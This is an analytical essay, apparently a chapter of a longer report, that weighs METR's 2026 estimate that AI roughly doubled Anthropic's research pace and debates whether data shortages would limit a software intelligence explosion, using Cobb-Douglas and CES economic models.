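Take-off models forecast what happens once AI does all the research, but by 2026 AI was already doing enough of it that researchers could look for an effect on the pace of progress. In the most detailed attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the recent acceleration came from AI. At first sight this counts against the sceptics' view, since extra labour seems to have sped up progress a great deal.

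### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

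The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
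| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across the test questions, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

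The unreleased models are the best reason to think the acceleration was real. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that progress in the public models alone could be a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible, and recent additions raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

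METR is less certain about the cause. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so METR was mainly observing people working faster with AI's help.

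#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. We would need these to judge how much experiments limit research.

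Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw nothing obvious that would stop progress from speeding up further in the coming year. This deserves some weight because METR saw data that nobody else outside Anthropic had seen. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, and even if there is a limit on how fast progress can go, it could be high enough to allow another year of acceleration.

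Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

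### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in labour, and Cotra (2026) calculates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats progress as coming from two sources, software and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from software. For the overall rate of progress to double, software must improve three times as fast if it previously supplied half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

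Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and compute, so research effort is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate. The uplift from AI (the factor by which it raises researchers' effective labour) must therefore keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months, though it could be much more or less.

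That is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, which would help far more than having ten times as many people. On this account, Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

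### Would strong complements look different?

The figure of 10 is not evidence that the Cobb-Douglas function is right, because Cotra used that function to derive it. Someone who thinks that labour and experiments are stronger complements would start from the same doubling and infer more labour. The table shows how much labour each view needs, with equal weights and compute fixed, before any allowance for harder ideas:

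| Pace of software progress | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | Only with unlimited labour |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 7.7 | 11 | Impossible |
| 3 times | 9 | 12 | 22 | Impossible |

To choose between the first three columns, we would need a separate estimate of how much labour has increased. The only published figure for October comes from staff polls, which are poor evidence. Employees voted by reacting to messages with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The employees were also judging their own work rather than their contribution to the company's progress.

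Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold uplift would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research thought an uplift this large was very unlikely at the time staff were reporting a factor of four.

But suppose the twelvefold figure is correct. With compute fixed, 12 times the labour would give about 3.5 times the research effort in the Cobb-Douglas case and 2.6 times with the factory estimate of ρ = −0.4. Cotra's range for software progress is 2 to 3 times, so the factory estimate fits a little better. If we add Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which nobody has measured, the effort needed is about 3.2 times, and Cobb-Douglas fits better.

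The weight on compute affects the result at least as much as ρ does, so uncertainty about this weight is enough to hide the effect of ρ. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, 12 times the labour gives only 2.3 times the effort in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.8 times at ρ = −0.4.

The doubling counts against the most extreme sceptics. At ρ = −1, effort could at most double with a fixed supply of experiments, so AI labour alone could not have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. Even this conclusion assumes that the number of useful experiments stayed on its old trend, and better software or more chips could have raised it above that trend.

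Formulas that are hard to tell apart today give very different forecasts. If the uplift rose tenfold again, from 12 to 120, research effort would more than triple in the Cobb-Douglas case, from 3.5 to 11. At ρ = −0.4 it would rise only from 2.6 to 4. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if further gains in labour keep producing progress, which the sceptics dispute.

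#### How long the speed-up lasts

How long the speed-up lasts could be more informative than how large it is. Suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year, that r and λ are both 1, and that software progress suddenly becomes 2.5 times as fast. After six months, the software is 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been on the old trend, and new improvements are harder to find by the same factor. Maintaining the pace then takes 5.7 times as much research effort as there would have been on the old trend (2.5 × 2.3).

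In the Cobb-Douglas case, this requires about 32 times the labour. At ρ = −0.4, no amount of labour can produce more effort than this, so the pace would have to drop from then on. If r is 2 instead, the company reaches the same ceiling after about a year. Cotra's increase, from a range of 4 to 9 up to about 10, is a modest allowance by comparison, so it implies either fairly high returns to research or a speed-up that had not lasted long.

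A sceptic should therefore expect the acceleration to fade during 2027, unless experiments need less compute or become more informative, or the supply of chips grows faster than before. METR's data already cover a year, but we can't count all of it, because AI was probably not the main cause of the acceleration at the beginning. To infer ρ from a fade, we would also need to know the returns to research better than we do now, since a low r would make the pace fade sooner whatever ρ is.

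### What happened to the chips?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Experimental compute could still have grown faster than before, because a company can move chips from serving customers to research, or use more of its research compute for small tests and less for final runs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, each additional chip for testing their ideas became more valuable, which gave the company a strong reason to expand research compute as their productivity rose. Tadepalli estimates that counting this expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

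The calculation uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, although Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on the exact formula. Assuming that both inputs grew by the same factor gives a similar figure. Labour would then account for 55% of the doublings in research effort, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

This argument is about Anthropic's incentives, so it doesn't show how much research compute the company actually added. Only growth above the old trend would help explain an acceleration. How much of the speed-up to credit to AI is also partly a matter of definition, because Anthropic would have added the chips in response to AI's help, and one could credit AI with their effect too. But the distinction between AI's labour and the added chips is essential for a software intelligence explosion, because a company with a fixed stock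 of chips gets the extra labour but not the extra experiments.

Growth in compute also makes ρ harder to estimate. Suppose a company has 12 times as much labour as before and three times as much experimental compute. Its research effort is then 6 times as high in the Cobb-Douglas case and 5.5 times as high at ρ = −0.4. The gap is smaller than it would be with fixed compute because labour has grown only four times as much as compute.

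One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. This suggests that some compute, at least enough for small tests, had been going unused for lack of coding time. Early gains of this kind are easy to get even if labour and experiments are strong complements, but they would run out once researchers had enough coded ideas to use all the compute.

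Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. A single snapshot can't show whether research compute grew with AI labour, but regular reports could, particularly if they separated experiments from final training runs. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it split compute between capabilities and safety, but dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

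### Working from code instead of polls

Another estimate of the uplift starts from how much code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note that some colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa of METR asked what this implies about their total research output.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If researchers used to spend half their time on it, and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa also let coding and other work be complements or substitutes, and found that the uplift stays within about 3% of 2.8 for any elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0.5 and 2.

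The implied uplift is close to 3 whether coding and other work are strong complements or close substitutes, because researchers choose how to spend the time AI saves. If the two are strong complements (σ = 0.5), researchers who code faster move most of their time to other tasks. To produce eight times the code anyway, they must have become 23 times as fast at coding, and the time this frees for other work is very valuable. If the two are close substitutes (σ = 3), researchers spend nearly all their time coding and only have to be 4.2 times as fast to produce the same amount of code.

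This σ measures how easily coding can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work, so Kwa's result does not mean that the trade-off between labour and experimental compute is unimportant. Kwa considers a σ below 0.5 unlikely, because researchers would then spend less than 17% of their time coding. The σ between labour and experimental compute could still be much lower.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers with access to AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa tried a factor of 1.83, which cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, the uplift is then 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also be writing convenient or fun programs that contribute little to research. Kwa's central estimate, after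 considering these problems, is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

An uplift of 2.8 raises research effort about 1.7-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, and 1.6-fold at ρ = −0.4. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula and gets 1.77; a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration was well short of a doubling. Kwa adds that compute was tripling each year, which by the same formula raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year without help from AI.

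The 12 that staff reported in October is much higher than 2.8. Some of the difference could be real, since the models improved in the meantime and Kwa deliberately left out help with anything except code. But people are bad at judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI explains part of that error and would not apply at Anthropic.

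METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures speed-up without relying on self-reports. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two models, so the uplift over working without AI could be much larger. The pilot covered a single task in which anyone can check progress by timing the script, and it did not vary how much compute participants had.

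## Does data from outside the data centre set a further limit?

METR could score that task with a timer, and an AI could practise it thousands of times inside the data centre. It couldn't practise running a hospital or negotiating a ceasefire that way, so some sceptics think AI could take over AI research completely and still lack the data to become good at most other things.

"Data" can mean three things in this argument:

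- **Results of AI experiments**, such as how much a new design improves a model. Getting more of them takes compute.
- **Training data**, the examples a model learns from. These include web pages, code and worked solutions, as well as the environments where models practise by reinforcement learning.
- **Real-world data**, the facts and practice that come only from acting in the world, such as whether customers want a product or whether a drone survives at the front.

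### One training set, many experiments

Experiments use up chip time but not training data, so a company can be short of experiments without being short of data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark, slowrun, that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and puts almost no limit on compute. A thousand attempts of equal size take a thousand times the compute of one, but no extra text. Forethought makes this point in reply to sceptics who say that running ever more experiments has required ever more data.

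Training data couldn't grow much in a software intelligence explosion anyway, because compute would be fixed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the usual approximation for a transformer's training compute, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training on ten times as many tokens with the same compute would therefore require a model a tenth of the size. Progress would have to come from better examples, or from algorithms that learn more from each one.

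Better training data has helped a great deal so far. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of public model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so data supplied about two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. The comparison also doesn't count how better designs made much larger training runs possible.

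Pretraining progress at OpenAI has sped up, which we might not expect if companies were running out of useful text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. But the unseen text is OpenAI's own code, so the result provides little evidence about subjects with few written examples.

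### Practice that a data centre can't provide

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed expects automated researchers in an isolated data centre to produce systems that keep scoring higher on tests without getting much better at real work.

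The argument starts from the observation that AI gets good at what it practises. Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. The internet contains programmers' actual work, but for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency (learning more from the same amount of data) doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

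Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. An AI needs a reliable test to know whether it has improved, and even in coding, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions to the SWE-Bench benchmark that automatic graders accept. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as what buyers will prefer when they see a new product. Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the related point that the tasks in the economy may change as companies deploy AI, which would make a simulation of today's work out of date. Bradley objects to modelling AI companies as black boxes that can improve "with no outside dependencies".

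The coding example is weaker evidence than it looks. AI has improved fastest at coding, so a flawed test can still lead to large real gains. Reed's point about missing information is harder to answer, though it applies more to running a business than to work such as accounting.

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed extends the argument to AI research itself. Coordinating dozens of projects or running an enormous computing cluster depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt to use it would fail. Such delays could lengthen take-off by several years. A software intelligence explosion would involve coordinating projects and running clusters, though not chipmaking.

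Transformer also interviewed Peter McIntyre, whose company, Trajectory Labs, builds reinforcement learning environments. McIntyre said that a shortage of experts already limits how many environments the company can build. For example, teaching models to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) takes specialists in such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited.

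### Accelerating in one field only

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate no matter how slowly the broad ones improve.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep translating into broad improvements. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithmic progress 20% faster, but a lack of data makes each further gain in efficiency add 30% less to broad capability. Broad capability then grows at 84% of its previous rate (1.2 × 0.7), so its growth slows while AI research speeds up. Reed in effect predicts this. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow acceleration might also include mathematics and much of coding, where results are easy to check.

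Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whom both Reed and Transformer cite for the sceptical side, has since changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that progress in narrow areas leads to broad progress. GPT-6 still can't do a video editor's job, but it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Patel also says that pretraining data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers could do without expertise in other fields.

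This is a good argument about pretraining, but Patel and Han studied public pretraining datasets, not the environments and demonstrations that AI companies now pay outside experts to make. Transformer reports that the companies' spending on external data has risen to billions of dollars a year, which suggests that their own researchers can't supply all the data they need.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson's report on data for Forethought distinguishes three ways in which data can fall short. A company may need more of the same kind of data (quantity), examples that show the same skills at a higher level (quality), or examples of skills its data don't include (coverage). The report then considers how each could slow AI down in three phases:

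| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | The same | Few examples of skills such as research taste |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve beyond human level | People have written nothing about newly invented techniques |
| Deployment across the economy | Little needed if AI learns as efficiently as people | Messy data may be good enough | AI has to collect examples of most jobs |

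Davidson accepts that data could significantly delay the first phase, and his answer to Reed is mainly about the third phase. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, according to an estimate from the Dwarkesh Podcast, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. This shows that much more efficient learning is possible, and Davidson expects automated researchers to find an algorithm that achieves it.

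Davidson thinks an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work elsewhere, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both. The transformer was designed for language but also works for images and robot control. Researchers could develop an algorithm on maths and code, then test it on unfamiliar games, accounting software and a few real-world tasks.

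AI would still have to learn each job. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors, but Davidson expects many to accept deals that give them sole use of the resulting AI. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

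Davidson and Reed therefore agree that AI needs data from the real world, but disagree about how much and how soon. The examples of transfer are encouraging, but AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of each game, and image models had plenty of images. Transformer mentions self-driving cars as a case where a similar approach has taken decades, because safety and practical problems limit how quickly one attempt can follow another.

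Reed also asks how researchers could choose between learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems. Patel suggests general tests, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, thinks that defining measures an AI can't game is most of the work. This part of Davidson's plan seems the hardest to evaluate in advance.

### The ceiling and the tax

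Davidson identifies two difficulties with data during the explosion itself. The first comes from the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best training data that people's expertise and existing work can easily provide. Up to this ceiling, companies can improve their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Beyond the ceiling, AI has to create better examples than any it has seen. This is harder than copying an expert, but it is possible, because people already write problems whose answers they can check even though they can't solve them.

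Davidson calls the second obstacle the paradigm tax. When AI first matches human researchers, it may still be much worse than they are at learning from a few examples. It would understand the transformer well because it had read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and one paper about the new technique won't be enough for AI to learn it. AI would have to produce a large and varied set of examples, or avoid promising techniques because they would take too much work to learn.

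Davidson argues that both data problems slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In an example from a footnote to the Forethought report, if there were no data problems, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With data problems, the two steps take 6 months and 1.5 months. Each takes 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. In the law of motion, θ, which sets the overall pace, is lower, while r stays the same.

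#### What the argument assumes

The conclusion follows if data problems slow every step by the same proportion, but problems that get worse from one step to the next work against acceleration. Before allowing for retraining, Forethought's central estimate was that the pace of progress doubles after about five doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If data problems made each doubling 15% harder than the one before, progress would not accelerate.

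The paradigm tax probably increases at first, because AI would replace familiar techniques gradually. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. If the delay built up to a factor of two over the first five doublings, progress would continue at a constant pace during those doublings and accelerate only afterwards. If the delay built up to a factor of 1.5 instead, progress would accelerate from the start, with each doubling taking about 6% less time than the last.

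Davidson also assumes that AI gets better at learning new techniques before the tax becomes too large. One reader of the report suggested that acceleration might require roughly human sample efficiency from the start, because research taste has to keep up with techniques that have little history. Davidson replies that AI could get by with constant checking, testing and a great deal of thinking. Wang and colleagues' experiments on predicting research results support the reader's view, since records of past results improved predictions much more than extra reasoning did.

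The argument also needs r to be above 1 without the help of human data. If better data supplied two-thirds of past efficiency gains and that source ran out completely, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.4. If improving data only became harder by a fixed proportion, r would not change. Davidson even describes a model in which r rises, because past progress was already slowing as data approached the human ceiling and this extra drag ends once AI passes it. He leans towards a single slowdown at the ceiling instead. (On scale-dependent improvements, which the data report said could block an explosion, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, now thinks the drag is probably small.)

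Estimates of r may also leave out part of the effort that went into data. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom training environments by the time AI research is automated, and doubts a software-only explosion partly because of this. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI counts staff and compute but not payments to outside experts. If those payments grew faster than staff and compute did, the true return to research is lower. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on what companies spend on data, so we can't tell how much lower.

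### Making data takes compute

Most ways around a shortage of data use more compute, which is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. A company can train on the same text repeatedly, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites a study that found almost no loss from up to four passes. After that, the gains shrink quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) got more from limited data by penalising large parameter values more strongly, which helps to prevent overfitting, and by combining the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens and no limit on compute, this approach could match the standard method with about a fifth of the data. A single model an eighth of the size kept 83% of the benefit of combining models and takes less compute to run, but the company still has to train the larger group first.

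Creating data above the human ceiling also takes a lot of inference. If an AI has to think 100 times as long as usual to produce an example better than its normal answers, each example takes about 100 times the compute. Practice in simulated environments needs compute for every attempt, including the failures. Transformer cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of AI companies' compute. Suppose a company spends 20% of its compute on data and 50% on experiments, then doubles the share for data by cutting experiments to 30%. It can then run 40% fewer experiments of the same size. If it already has far more AI researchers than its experiments can use, and researchers and experiments are complements, its research effort also falls by about 40%.

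The company also has to test whether the new data work. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many improvements to pretraining data by training models on different versions. This makes data easier to improve with AI labour, but it means that overcoming a shortage of data requires more experiments. Some of these would have to be large, since filtering that helps a small model can harm a bigger one.

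A more sample-efficient algorithm could ease the shortages of both data and compute. If a model of the same size needed half as many tokens, and the algorithm did no extra work on each one, the formula 6 × N × D implies that training would take half the compute. The same chips could then run twice as many experiments. But finding such an algorithm would take experiments, and a method that saves data by doing more computation on each example might leave the company able to run fewer experiments than before.
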